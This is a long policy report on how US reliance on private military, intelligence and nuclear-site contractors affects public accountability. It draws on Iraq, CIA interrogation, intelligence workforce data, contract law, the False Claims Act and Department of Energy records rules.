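To measure concern, the researchers told a group of Americans about deaths in Iraq, either of soldiers or of private security contractors. According to Avant's summary in UCI News' *Guns for hire* (2007), participants felt just as sad and angry about the contractors as about the soldiers, and the news had nearly identical effects on their support for the war. However, they generally believed that soldiers served out of patriotism and contractors for money. According to The American Interest, most did not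 conclude that contractors were greedy, but assumed that anyone who volunteered for an unpopular foreign war must badly need the work.

This is the best available evidence that contracting weakens political responsibility by hiding deaths rather than by making people indifferent to them. But failing to find a difference in one experiment doesn't show that none exists. Participants were also told about the deaths by a researcher, whereas newspaper readers might skip a story about a contractor that they would have read about a soldier. And Americans might react less strongly to the death of an Iraqi driver than to that of an American guard.

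*Public Attitudes toward Private Military Companies* reports a later, nationally representative survey in which people who believed that these companies were driven by profit or escaped accountability were less willing to see the government use them, especially in combat. People who thought private firms saved money were more willing. The survey covered the use of the companies, not their employees' deaths, and it does not show whether the beliefs caused the attitudes or the reverse. Still, it suggests that more knowledge about contractors would make many Americans more critical of the officials who hire them.

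### Can officials blame the company?

In laboratory games, people can escape some blame by acting through someone else. In a typical game, one player divides a sum of money, and the player who gets the smaller share can punish the unfairness. That player punishes less when the first player hands the decision to an intermediary. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* found in experiments that this happens even when the intermediary has no real power. A government that hires a company to do something unpopular might hope for the same effect.

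Experiments on contracting have mostly not found that it shields politicians from blame. In *Can Hierarchy Dodge Bullets?*, Johnson, Geva and Meier (2019) asked Americans about a failed mission to protect a US diplomat abroad, telling some that regular military personnel had carried it out and others that a private company had. People thought less of the performance when a company was used, which may have increased the blame. The researchers concluded that the public would hold politicians accountable, directly or indirectly.

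In *Private and Public Bullets*, the same researchers (Johnson, Geva and Meier, 2019) also tested whether politicians get credit for success. They gave 211 students at Texas A&M University a story about terrorists attacking an American ambassador's motorcade in Turkmenistan. Either US Marines or guards from a fictional company, Atlas Security, fought them off, killing or capturing either seven or 21 attackers. Half the students also saw a chart of the military chain of command. The success improved students' opinion of the guards' performance, but did not directly earn credit for the guards or the Secretary of Defense.

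These experiments probably make blame easier to assign than it is in real life. In the Turkmenistan story, every student read that the Secretary of Defense had announced the new system of guards, which made the link to a senior official clear. Newspaper readers in 2004 were not given such a clear link. Johnson and colleagues review earlier research suggesting that this link matters a great deal. In one experiment about the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, participants were more likely to blame the president when they learned how the president was connected to the agency involved. In two others about local services, contracting out a failed service did not reduce blame for politicians, and in one of them, reminding participants that a politician was involved increased it.

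The experiments suggest that contractors protect officials from blame mainly when the public can't see who hired the contractors. The best-known denials about Abu Ghraib came from the companies, CACI and Titan, not from officials. Minow argues that the military should not be able to distance itself from what the employees of a company it hires do, just as the company should not be able to distance itself from what its subcontractors do.

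### Blackwater and Congress

The Nisour Square scandal is the main evidence against the claim that contractors shield officials from political responsibility. Within weeks, a House committee publicly questioned Blackwater's founder, Erik Prince. Richard Griffin, the assistant secretary of state whose bureau supervised the company, resigned in October 2007, so an identifiable official faced consequences for how the government had used contractors. Blackwater later lost its State Department contract for guarding diplomats, worth around $1 billion.

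The political consequences did not reach the most senior officials, but they seldom do when soldiers are at fault either. Most of the people convicted over Abu Ghraib were soldiers, and when Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, offered to resign over the scandal, President Bush kept him in office.

The scandal also changed policy. Gambone and McGarry's *A Wolf By the Ears* describes an agreement at the end of 2007 in which the State and Defense departments set common rules for armed contractors, including when they could use force, and promised a shared database of them. In 2008 an agreement with Iraq made contractors subject to Iraqi law. The House voted overwhelmingly to let American courts try contractors working for any agency, but the Senate never passed the bill.

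Scandals draw attention to particular incidents, though, and much less to the decision to rely on contractors. A few months before Nisour Square, the Pew Research Center (2007) studied press coverage of private security companies in Iraq and found continuing coverage in the largest news outlets and in smaller newspapers near a company's headquarters. It found that two newspapers near Blackwater's base had published 158 articles mentioning the company, but only about a quarter of that coverage dealt with the role of such companies as private military forces.

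Congress can question an administration about contractors at any time, but it has fewer occasions to do so than with troops. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending armed forces into hostilities, but it does not apply to contractors. The American Interest contrasts the fierce debate over sending 20,000 more troops to Iraq in 2007 with the much larger, almost unnoticed increase in contractors in the spring of 2004. The size of the 2004 increase is hard to verify because nobody kept a reliable count. Gambone and McGarry report that the number of contractors with security duties grew from 10,000 in 2003 to almost 30,000 in 2007.

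Once contractors were in Iraq, many of the regular reports to Congress gave no information about individual contracts or companies, and the public knew even less. The terms of the State Department's contract for diplomatic guards became public in September 2008, a year after Nisour Square, and only because a journalist requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, according to *New Light on Private Security Contractors in Iraq* (Aftergood, 2008).

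However, Congress knew at least some of what was happening. It funded the war, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that contracts made up almost 20 percent of the funding for operations in Iraq. After the killings in Fallujah and the abuse at Abu Ghraib, Congress ordered the Pentagon to find a way to count contractors. Members could have attached stricter conditions to the money but mostly didn't, probably because few voters were asking them to.

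### Why better numbers may not be enough

Publishing information about contractors in Iraq did not by itself create political pressure. By 2009, quarterly contractor counts and an approximate number of deaths were publicly available. Yet The American Interest noted that year that nobody in the debate over bringing the troops home had said what should happen to the nearly equal number of contractors.

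American soldiers have families and home towns in congressional districts, so local newspapers and members of Congress pay attention when they die. Most contractors in Iraq had no such ties to the United States. In the summer of 2008, about 83 percent of the Department of Defense's contractors there were not American citizens. Their relatives could not vote in American elections, and few had a local newspaper that American politicians read.

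Some people see advantages in using contractors to reduce the political consequences of military action. *Military Contractors & the American Way of War* (Avant and de Nevers 2011) argues that private companies can recruit quickly worldwide and could strengthen international peace efforts, but can also serve aims that the public does not support. A president might use contractors to help stop a massacre in a country that most voters don't care about. The same freedom lets a president underestimate what a war will require and then hire more contractors when the plan fails, which is roughly what happened in Iraq.

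The experiment on soldiers' and contractors' deaths suggests two fairly simple remedies. The Pentagon could announce contractor deaths alongside military ones, and Congress could set a single ceiling for troops and contractors together. The ceiling would have to include foreign employees, or companies could avoid it as they did in Colombia. Both measures would give reporters and members of Congress a number to ask about, while still allowing the government to use contractors. They would do less for the foreign workers who make up most of the total, because those workers' families could not vote in American elections.

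## Intelligence agencies that depend on contract staff

The Pentagon publishes numbers that could support a single ceiling for troops and contractors, but intelligence agencies keep the size of their workforces secret and have struggled to count their own contractors. Those contractors write assessments, question prisoners and maintain classified networks. This work is closer to the core of government than guarding convoys, and harder to reconcile with the American rule that only officials may do certain work.

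### Work reserved for officials

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines a function as inherently governmental if it is so intimately related to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. That definition settles few real cases, so in 2011 the White House added two tests. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011) reserves work that meets either test for federal employees. The first test is based on the nature of the work. Arresting a person, for example, is an exercise of sovereign power even if the officer has little choice about it. The second is based on discretion. Work is reserved for officials if the person doing it can commit the government to one course of action over another, unless existing guidance limits the choice and an official reviews it.

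The office gave accountability as its reason. It wanted significant decisions to come from people who answer to the president and are subject to the laws on federal employees' conduct. Its list of reserved work includes combat, the command of military forces, and the direction and control of intelligence operations.

A looser category covers work "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions, such as drafting policy documents, preparing responses to freedom-of-information requests or guarding detainees. Companies may do this work, but an agency must first consider using its own employees. If it hires a company, it must set out the range of acceptable decisions and assign enough qualified officials to oversee the contractor.

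About 30,000 people sent the office a form letter asking it to reserve all intelligence activities for officials. The office added combat and some kinds of wartime security to its list of reserved functions, but not intelligence collection or analysis. Nobody can enforce the policy in court. Even a ruling that the Constitution makes a function governmental would not necessarily stop the executive branch from contracting it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*. When the Trump administration rewrote the procurement regulations, it kept both the section on inherently governmental functions and the 2011 policy, according to *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 7* (Koses, 2025).

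### Targets, reports and servers

Choosing whom to attack is one of the clearest examples of work reserved for government. A military officer gives the order, but relies on what other people see. In February 2010, American helicopters killed at least 15 Afghan civilians in Uruzgan province after a drone crew had followed their vehicles for hours. The Los Angeles Times reported the next year that the Army's investigator was surprised to learn that a contractor in Florida had overseen the analysts watching the drone's video. The arrangement probably complied with the rules because the contractor gave no orders. The contractor was also not the main problem, since the Air Force crew played down the analysts' warnings that children might be present. But if the analysts had missed the children, the officer would have made a lawful decision based on a contractor's mistake.

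An intelligence report is harder to classify. Giving advice and gathering information normally fall outside the definition, but the procurement office also says that a contractor's work must not come so close to the final product that it pre-empts the official's judgement. Under the same contract, the missile analyst who returned to her old desk as a contractor could be within that rule or in breach of it. If her branch chief questions her sources and rewrites her conclusions, she is an adviser. If the chief has a dozen assessments due that day and signs hers after a glance, she has in effect decided the agency's position.

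A systems administrator may be able to open files that most analysts never see, yet running a server looks like routine maintenance, which the definition normally excludes. Edward Snowden, who gave journalists a large collection of National Security Agency (NSA) documents in 2013, worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and had been a systems administrator. The office's list of closely associated work includes jobs with access to sensitive information, except where the government's security programme for cleared companies covers that access. That programme deals mainly with whether a person or firm can be trusted with secrets, and much less with whether an official should be doing the job. Engineers whom AI companies place in military units raise a similar question.

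Closer supervision would help in all three examples, but procurement rules limit it. If officials continuously direct a company's staff, the arrangement becomes a "personal services" contract, which agencies may sign only with permission from Congress because it bypasses the normal hiring laws. Agencies therefore have to supervise contract staff closely enough to keep control of the work, but without directing them as they would their own employees.

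Intelligence agencies seem to have had trouble staying within those limits. The Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community and Its Use of Contractors* (2015) notes that for several years the agencies' official definition of contract staff called them "functionally indistinguishable" from the government staff they supported. That wording is close to the legal description of personal services. In 2014 a senior intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies knew of one instance in which they had used personal services contracts, for a limited time and with high-level approval.

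### How agencies come to depend on contractors

Congress caps each agency's staff every year in a classified schedule, and the Director of National Intelligence may exceed the cap for civilians by only a few percent. An agency with money but no vacant posts can still add workers through a contract. In a 2006 workforce plan, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, admitted that arbitrary ceilings and uncertain funding left agencies "no choice but to use contractors" for some work close to the kind reserved for government employees.

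Ceilings on agency staff numbers mattered most after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The agencies had shrunk after the Cold War, when they were encouraged to outsource as much as possible, and they suddenly needed linguists, analysts and engineers. Companies could supply them faster than the agencies could hire them. Waterman (2007) reported in *Unveiling US Intel Spending And Contractors* that the number of company sites the NSA had cleared for secret work rose from 41 in 2002 to 1,265 in 2006.

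Contractors then hired staff with security clearances away from government. Vetting a newcomer can take many months, so a company bidding for urgent work prefers people who already have a clearance, and most of those people work for the government or recently did. They can usually keep the clearance when they move to a better-paid private job. According to the 2006 plan, contractors recruited employees whom the government had trained and vetted, then leased them back at a higher price. The Senate Intelligence Committee estimated in 2007 that a civilian employee cost $126,500 a year on average and a contractor doing comparable work about $250,000. That year the CIA moved to stop companies from hiring its officers before they retired and sending them back to the agency within 18 months.

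When an employee leaves an intelligence agency, the agency loses some of the knowledge it needs to judge a contractor's work. An audit by the Senate committee's staff, begun in 2008, found too few experienced people to oversee billions of dollars in purchases and raised concerns about contractors helping to oversee those purchases. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2014 an ODNI official suggested the office might not be able to keep enough contracting officers and lawyers. An agency in that position can't easily bring the work back in-house, because the people who know how to do it now work for the contractor.

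Contracting can make sense when an agency needs rare expertise for only a year. But a temporary arrangement can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### Seventy percent of what?

The best-known figure on intelligence contracting is that 70 percent of the US intelligence budget goes to contractors. Shorrock (2007) first published it in *The Corporate Takeover of U.S. Intelligence*. It came from a slide that Terri Everett, ODNI's senior procurement official, had shown at a conference that May.

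ODNI objected within weeks. It said the slides' bar graphs were based on a "small, anecdotal sample" of contracting activity and could not support any breakdown of the budget, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Dismisses Inadvertent Release of Intel Budget Data*. The office had an obvious interest in playing down the figure, but it did not publish a better one.

Even an accurate figure for contract spending would not show much about who does the agencies' analysis, because contracts also pay for satellites, computer systems and rent. An agency could spend most of its money on companies while its own employees wrote every report.

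In 2006 the intelligence agencies began an annual inventory of "core contract personnel", contractors who work alongside government staff and give them direct technical, managerial or administrative support. The inventory excludes cleaners, cafeteria workers and people who build equipment. In fiscal 2007 core contractors made up 27 percent of the total workforce. The agencies also had about 100,000 civilian and military employees, which implies roughly 37,000 core contractors. The contractors' share fell to 24 percent in 2009 and 23 percent in 2010.

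According to the inventory, 27 percent of contract staff supported collection and operations in 2007 and 19 percent supported analysis, so nearly half supported the central work of spying. Almost three-quarters worked on government premises.

Agencies gave unique expertise as the reason for using 56 percent of their contractors. They said that 11 percent were doing work that employees would have done if there had been money to hire them. Agencies attributed only 5 percent to sudden surges in work and another 3 percent to one-off projects, although officials often defend contractors as a flexible reserve for emergencies.

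In *Civilian Intelligence Community* (2014), GAO concluded that it could not reliably determine how many contractors the CIA, ODNI and six smaller intelligence offices in civilian departments used, or why. It had examined their inventories of contract personnel for fiscal 2010 and 2011 and a sample of 287 contract records. The definition of core contract personnel had changed over the years, agencies calculated full-time staff in different ways, and some cost figures were wrong or inconsistent. The review did not cover the NSA or the other military agencies, which employ much of the intelligence workforce.

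GAO also found that only two of the departments it reviewed, Homeland Security and State, had written procedures for the extra scrutiny that closely associated work requires. ODNI, the CIA and the Departments of Justice, Energy and the Treasury had not finished theirs, more than two years after the 2011 policy took effect.

The inventory problem stems partly from poor management, which more and better-trained staff could fix. The public is uninformed for a separate reason, as the inventories seem to remain classified. The intelligence committees receive annual estimates, which a 2014 law expanded to include descriptions of what contract collectors and analysts do. But the most recent public percentage found for this report dates from fiscal 2010.

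### Staff cuts in 2025 and 2026

Newer official figures cover cuts to government staff but include little about contractors. A fact sheet that ODNI released in August 2025 described proposed cuts of about $1.3 billion a year in wasteful contracts and duplicate staff across the 18 intelligence agencies. It did not break that sum down between contracts and staff. It also announced an effort to "rebalance" civilians and contractors, with no target for either.

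Nextgov's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025) reported that the NSA had shed about 2,000 civilian employees that year. A Maryland state document had put the NSA's civilian and military workforce at around 39,000 in 2024. The Record described plans to cut an estimated 1,200 positions at the CIA.

ODNI shrank from about 2,000 people in January 2025 to about 1,300 by mid-June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In late July, the agency's acting head announced a 30 percent staff reduction (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). By November, the new director, Jay Clayton, was asking some of the people who had left to return, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

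The effect of staff cuts on dependence on contractors is hard to estimate. If contractors still made up 23 percent of the workforce before the cuts, a 5 percent fall in government staff, roughly the NSA's cut, would raise their share only to about 24 percent, assuming the number of contractors stayed the same. Losing the government staff who supervise contractors may matter more. ODNI collects the contractor inventory, so cuts there could make an already weak count less reliable. The Department of Defense also sought about 48,400 fewer civilian posts in its fiscal 2026 budget request than the year before. Inside Government Contracts (2026) notes that the agencies GAO discussed in its review of those cuts include the two that manage and audit defence contracts.

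### Three programmes that went wrong

The Pentagon set up the Counterintelligence Field Activity in 2002 to protect its people and bases from spies and terrorists. The office's size was secret, but by some estimates contractors made up as much as 70 percent of its staff. The office kept a database of possible threats called TALON. In December 2005, NBC News revealed that the database included peaceful anti-war meetings, one of them at a Quaker meeting house in Florida. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that collecting the reports had been lawful but that the office had ignored a rule requiring it to review them within 90 days.

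Many of those reports came from the armed forces' own security staff, so contractors were not solely to blame for them. Companies had a clearer role in the office's other scandal. Mitchell Wade, founder of the contractor MZM, pleaded guilty in 2006 to bribing Randy Cunningham, a California congressman who helped MZM win defence work, including with the Counterintelligence Field Activity. Cunningham sat on the House Intelligence Committee, which was supposed to oversee such programmes. The Pentagon closed the database in 2007 and the office in 2008.

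James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen had been Air Force psychologists in a programme that trained American troops to withstand interrogation. In 2002, as CIA contractors, they proposed using methods like those used in the training on al-Qaeda prisoners, including waterboarding, which makes a person feel they are drowning. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the CIA's interrogation programme, whose summary came out in 2014, neither man had ever worked as an interrogator or had specialised knowledge of al-Qaeda. They interrogated some prisoners themselves and helped judge whether the methods worked.

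The two men formed a company in 2005, and the CIA paid it $81 million before ending the contract in 2009. The agency also agreed to cover the company's legal costs. By 2008, contractors filled 85 percent of the jobs in the CIA's detention and interrogation operations. In its reply to the committee, the CIA accepted that it should have done more to prevent a conflict of interest when the people who designed and used the techniques also evaluated them.

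Two former prisoners and the family of Gul Rahman, who died in CIA custody in 2002, sued the psychologists under the Alien Tort Statute. They settled in 2017, shortly before trial. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Cisco* would now block a suit like theirs.

Michael Furlong, a Pentagon official, organised a network of contractors in Afghanistan that was officially meant to supply commanders with information about the country's politics and tribes. The New York Times reported in March 2010 that the contractors, who included former CIA and special forces officers, were also locating suspected militants in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and that the military had used some of their information to attack people. Lockheed Martin held the main contract, worth more than $20 million, and several smaller companies did the work under it. Pentagon rules barred the military from hiring contractors as spies.

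The CIA's station in Kabul had complained about the network months before the story appeared. An internal Pentagon inquiry later concluded that Furlong had set up unauthorised intelligence-gathering and misled senior officers about it. He denied this and said his superiors had approved the work. If he was telling the truth, they shared responsibility for the failure with him and the companies he hired.

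### The same failures without contractors

A defender of contracting can argue that these programmes failed because they were secret, and that government employees would have done the same things with as little scrutiny. The best test is to look at similar secret programmes from those years that relied mostly on government staff, which are not hard to find.

| Type of failure | Heavy use of contractors | Mainly government staff |
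|---|---|---|
| Surveillance inside the United States | Counterintelligence Field Activity | NSA surveillance without warrants, from 2001 |
| Abusive interrogation | CIA programme | Military interrogation of Mohammed al-Qahtani at Guantánamo, 2002–2003 |
| Spying outside normal channels | Furlong's network | Pentagon's Strategic Support Branch |
| Mass leak of secret files | Edward Snowden, 2013 | Chelsea Manning, 2010 |

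The NSA monitored some Americans' international communications without asking the court that normally approves such surveillance. President Bush authorised this in October 2001, and the agency's inspector general did not learn of it until 2002. Telephone companies helped, but the government made the decision and ran the operation.

Military interrogators deprived al-Qahtani of sleep, exposed him to cold and humiliated him for weeks. Susan Crawford, the Pentagon official who decided which Guantánamo cases went to trial, concluded that this amounted to torture. The armed forces brought these methods to Guantánamo, and the methods came partly from resistance training that Mitchell and Jessen had worked on. The Strategic Support Branch sent Defense Department intelligence teams abroad with little CIA involvement. When the Washington Post described the branch in 2005, some members of Congress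 complained that nobody had told them about it. Manning was an Army intelligence analyst.

These comparisons suggest that none of the four kinds of failure required outsourcing. Secrecy and permissive orders from the top were enough to cause them. In the CIA's case, senior officials requested the harsh methods and Justice Department lawyers approved them, so replacing the psychologists with staff officers would probably not have protected the prisoners. A CIA employee ran the prison where Gul Rahman died, and prosecutors charged nobody over his death.

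Some differences remain. Wade's bribes depended on a company wanting a contract. Mitchell and Jessen stood to earn millions if the CIA believed their methods worked, and no salaried officer had a comparable financial stake. But career incentives can also distort an officer's judgement, and the Senate committee accused CIA staff of exaggerating the programme's results too. Furlong's network is the best evidence that outsourcing itself weakened control. The Strategic Support Branch at least had a place in the military chain of command, whereas a harmless-sounding contract description and several layers of companies helped hide what people in Furlong's network were being paid to do.

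The military also corrected course faster than the CIA. Defense Secretary Rumsfeld approved harsh interrogation methods for Guantánamo in December 2002 and withdrew the approval about six weeks later, after the Navy's top lawyer objected. The CIA programme lasted in some form until 2009. The CIA had also restricted knowledge of its programme much more tightly, so fewer people were in a position to object, and the difference may not be due to contractors.

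Four pairs of cases can't show how often contracting makes secret work go wrong. They come from programmes that journalists, investigators or leakers exposed, which may differ from those that stayed hidden. Both the government programmes and the contractor-heavy ones involved companies and officials. Nobody outside government knows how many secret programmes of each kind existed, so outsiders can't compare failure rates. The intelligence agencies' inspectors general could attempt a fairer comparison because they can examine both kinds of programme and question contractors as well as staff. They would need a reliable contractor inventory to choose the programmes from.

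## Whether contract terms and competition can replace public controls

Most of the failures described so far happened under contracts that officials wrote loosely or barely supervised. Defenders of contracting blame careless officials rather than contracting itself, and argue that better terms could have prevented many of these failures. If they are right, the third premise of the case against outsourcing is false, because something can make up for the public scrutiny lost when a contractor takes over.

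### The case for governing by contract

In *Extending Public Accountability Through Privatization* (2006), the Harvard law professor Jody Freeman argues that outsourcing can make companies more accountable to the public. A private company ordinarily owes the public no explanation of its decisions, but the government can demand one as a condition of payment. She calls this "publicization", in which companies commit themselves to public goals in exchange for lucrative government work.

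Freeman (2001), in *The Contracting State*, predicted that pressure to build fairness, rationality and accountability into government contracts would grow as governments signed more of them. But Freeman conceded that agencies may lack the capacity to oversee such terms, and that people who depend on a contracted service may be unable to enforce them.

The law professor Alexander Volokh (2012) doubts that the line between employee and contractor matters much in itself. His paper, *Privatization and the Elusive Employee-Contractor Distinction*, points out that a state can act only through people, and that it pays nearly all of them. He accepts that different kinds of pay create different incentives, but thinks only evidence can show which arrangement works better in a given case. Officials sometimes have more control over a company than over employees, because they can decline to renew the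 company's contract, while civil-service rules protect employees. Commissioners in Bay County, Florida, hired a company to run the county jail after the sheriff would not assure them that conditions would improve.

In a later review, *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, Volokh (2026) asks critics of privatization to imagine a clever advocate who answers every past failure with a new contract term. For example, if freedom-of-information law doesn't cover companies, the government can make disclosure a condition of the contract. Companies that dislike the condition need not bid, and Volokh expects that someone will accept almost any condition at the right price.

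Volokh's argument that contract terms can make contractors accountable is a good answer to anyone who thinks contractors are unaccountable by nature. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to hire guards next month, and Volokh says that the absence of such terms from real contracts may give an ordinary voter good reason to oppose a proposal. Some of the philosophers he criticises also think that certain decisions must come from officials acting in the public's name, however good the contract. Their objection is about legitimacy, so it could be correct even if contractors were easier to scrutinise than civil servants.

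### What Dickinson would put in the contracts

Dickinson has the most specific proposals. Under them, contracts would name the treaties on torture and the protection of civilians that a company's staff must follow, whereas existing contracts mostly tell staff to obey applicable law. The new contracts would also specify training, set performance benchmarks, require the company to evaluate itself, and pay for enough trained government monitors. Outside bodies would accredit companies and hear grievances.

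One study compared all the publicly available Iraq contracts with state and local contracts for services such as prisons and health care, and found that the Iraq contracts fell far short of them. State and local governments had already shown that stricter terms were practical. In 2007, four years into the war, a State Department panel was still urging the department to tell its guards to fire only aimed shots and take care not to hit bystanders.

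Contract terms later improved, but supervision lagged. A 2009 audit found that the officials monitoring Blackwater's contract were special agents who spent most of their time on their own protective missions.

Companies say they already face harsher discipline than agencies because they can lose dissatisfied customers and can quickly fire bad employees. A House committee's staff counted 122 guards whom Blackwater had fired from its Iraq work by October 2007. One of them had shot dead a bodyguard of Iraq's vice president on Christmas Eve 2006, after drinking. Blackwater's founder, Erik Prince, told Congress that the company had fired and fined the man and could do nothing more. Within about two months, another contractor hired him to work in Kuwait, and prosecutors never charged him.

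Industry self-regulation did little better in this case. Blackwater belonged to the International Peace Operations Association, a trade association with a code of conduct, but resigned its membership when the association opened a review after the Nisour Square shootings.

Governments can make membership of an accreditation scheme compulsory so that companies cannot opt out. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross began an international effort that led to a code of conduct for security companies in 2010, and the U.S. State and Defense departments have since required security contractors to meet outside standards. But a department can enforce such a requirement only on companies it has identified, and by 2021 the Pentagon had still not identified all of its security contractors.

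Dickinson also wants companies to have compliance officers like the military's lawyers, who advise commanders in the field and can urge them to punish soldiers. She thinks these lawyers are effective partly because other military lawyers have a say in their promotion. A compliance officer whose salary and career depend on the company would lack that protection, so this is probably the hardest of her proposals to achieve by contract.

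### Suing companies that defraud the government

The False Claims Act lets private people enforce honest billing even when officials are inattentive. Congress passed it in 1863, after suppliers cheated the Union Army. Anyone with evidence that a company knowingly billed the government falsely can sue on the government's behalf. The suit stays secret while the Justice Department decides whether to take it over. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, and the person who sued usually receives 15 to 30 percent of the money.

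The Justice Department reported recoveries of more than $2.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and a record of more than $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025. Most of the 2025 money came from health care, but defence and intelligence contractors pay too. In 2023 Booz Allen Hamilton agreed to pay $377 million to settle a former employee's allegation that it had billed the government for costs of its commercial and foreign business. In 2024 Raytheon agreed to pay $428 million for inflated prices on defence contracts.

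The False Claims Act can work even when the government is reluctant to pursue a case. Two whistleblowers sued Custer Battles, a security company in Iraq, and the Justice Department declined to join them. In 2006 a jury awarded about $10 million for fraud on a contract to help replace Iraq's currency. The trial judge threw out the verdict, but an appeals court reversed his decision in 2009.

Nothing similar exists for a wasteful agency. Employees can report waste to an inspector general, but federal courts generally refuse to hear taxpayer suits over how an agency spends its money. In this respect, outsourcing adds a channel of accountability.

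The channel covers only fraud, though, and much of the harm that contractors do involves no false bill. The company in the checkpoint example would have defrauded nobody by selling poor software honestly. It could be liable if it skipped a test that its contract required and billed as though it had done it. Even then, lax supervision could help the company. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that if the government pays in full while knowing that a company broke a requirement, this is very strong evidence that the requirement did not matter to the decision to pay.

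The whistleblower provisions also face a constitutional challenge. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that private people may not bring these suits, because they would be exercising the powers of a federal officer without being appointed as one. Other courts had upheld the provisions. If the Florida ruling prevailed, government officials alone would again decide whether to sue.

### Who owns the files at the nuclear sites

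The nuclear weapons laboratories and factories are the best test of whether contract terms can replace public controls, because companies and universities have run them under secrecy since the Second World War. At most of them, the contract and a Department of Energy regulation together give the public more access to contractors' files than the Freedom of Information Act alone would.

The Department of Energy's standard clause, *Access to and ownership of records* (2024), makes all records that an operator creates or acquires in doing the work government property, except for some listed categories. The department's regulations (Department of Energy, 2022) also commit it to releasing government-owned records, even if only the contractor holds them, unless a FOIA exemption applies.

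| File at a contractor-run site | Owner | Access for a FOIA requester |
|---|---|---|
| Most records of the work itself | Government | Yes, wherever the file is, subject to exemptions |
| Work records that the contractor certifies as commercially valuable, or for which it claims legal privilege | Government | Only if the government holds a copy, subject to exemptions |
| Personnel, purchasing, legal and licensing files, and confidential company finances | Contractor, with some exceptions | Only if the file has become an agency record |

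Public access to contractors' records depends as much on an agency's regulations as on its contract terms. In the Forest Service case, the agency owned a consultancy's files, but that did not make them agency records. The Department of Energy avoids that result by promising in its regulations to release the contractor records it owns, though it could withdraw that promise.

Officials can bargain away only some of the government's rights to contractors' records. The Department of Energy's *Access to and ownership of records* allows them to let an operator own files in the categories the clause lists, but not to limit the government's right to inspect, copy and audit those files. Under the department's *Acquisition Regulation* (2014), the clause also applies to subcontractors on potentially hazardous work. It does not cover most other subcontractors' files.

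Small changes in contract wording can affect who owns records. In December 2024 the Department of Energy accidentally deleted four of the five categories of contractor-owned files from its standard clause, and it did not restore them until July 2025. The department said the omission would significantly reduce the records that belong to contractors (Department of Energy, 2025). Existing contracts kept their own wording, so the mistake probably changed little in practice.

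Two recent disputes involving John Vistica show how the system works. Vistica wanted documents about a NASA project to design a nuclear reactor for the Moon. Battelle Energy Alliance, which operates Idaho National Laboratory, had run the competition for the design work.

In February 2026, John T. Vistica won an appeal over the agreements behind the competition. *In the Matter of John T. Vistica* (DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals, 2026) held that files a contractor owns may still be agency records, and that the department's Idaho office had to give its own reasons for its refusal. The office had instead forwarded an email from a Battelle employee, and when asked how it had searched its files, it described Battelle's search.

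In July John Vistica lost an appeal over the design summaries that companies had submitted, although he had offered to accept them with the main text blacked out. The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the Matter of John Vistica* (2026) found that the summaries were purchasing files, which the contract gave to Battelle. The department's right to inspect and copy them fell far short of control, and nobody in the Idaho office appeared to have read them. NASA had acknowledged receiving the studies, so a request to NASA might have a better chance.

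The Department of Energy used to be less open. *Privatization and the Freedom of Information Act* (Feiser, 1999) reports that in January 1998 the department refused to give nuclear watchdog groups documents held by its contractors, who did over 80 percent of its work at the time. Public pressure has had some effect since. The department proposed dropping a rule that favours releasing even exempt records if disclosure serves the public interest, but kept it after all 14 public comments opposed the change (Department of Energy, 2014).

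If the Pentagon adopted the same clause and regulation, the checkpoint log would belong to the government, and a reporter could request it while it was still on the company's server. But if the company certified that disclosure would harm its business, the reporter couldn't get the log until officials obtained a copy. The missile analyst's training file would probably stay with her firm as an employment record.

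### Rocky Flats

One of the worst failures of contract supervision also happened at a nuclear site. The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons, and Rockwell International had run it since 1975. In June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, which belonged to the Department of Energy, to investigate whether Rockwell's handling of waste had broken environmental law.

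The contract contained the kind of incentive that reformers recommend, because Rockwell's fees depended on the department's ratings of its performance, including on safety and the environment. Rockwell was mixing sludge from waste ponds with cement to make solid blocks, and by late 1986 it knew that some of them were not solid. The department did not find out until 1988, when blocks leaked, and Rockwell kept collecting fees in the meantime.

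The department was partly to blame. In a 1986 memo, it had described some of the plant's waste facilities as illegal. It also needed the plutonium cores, so the officials judging Rockwell's environmental record worked for an organisation with a strong interest in keeping production going.

Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine. Prosecutors charged no individuals, although the grand jury reportedly wanted to indict people at both the company and the department. James Stone, an engineer whom Rockwell had laid off, sued under the False Claims Act weeks after the raid. In 1999 a jury found about $1.4 million in damages, which the court tripled. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that Stone could not share in the award, because he had no direct knowledge of the particular failure behind the verdict.

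Outsourcing arguably helped at Rocky Flats, since prosecutors can charge a company but not a federal department. The case shows that a performance fee gives a company a reason to hide bad news when the customer relies on the company's own reports. It doesn't show that the department's rule on releasing contractors' files fails, because the raid came five years before the department adopted that rule.

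The Department of Energy has since used fees more effectively. In 2014, a waste drum that staff at Los Alamos had packed with the wrong material burst in an underground store in New Mexico, which closed for almost three years. The department withheld about 90 percent of the fee the laboratory's operator could have earned that year, and later opened the contract to competition.

### Few suppliers and unwilling officials

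The University of California ran Los Alamos alone until 2006 and then as part of a consortium. When a new consortium took over the laboratory in 2018, the university was a member of that one too. Few organisations can run a nuclear weapons laboratory, so competition changed the university's partners but kept the university, which had the most experience.

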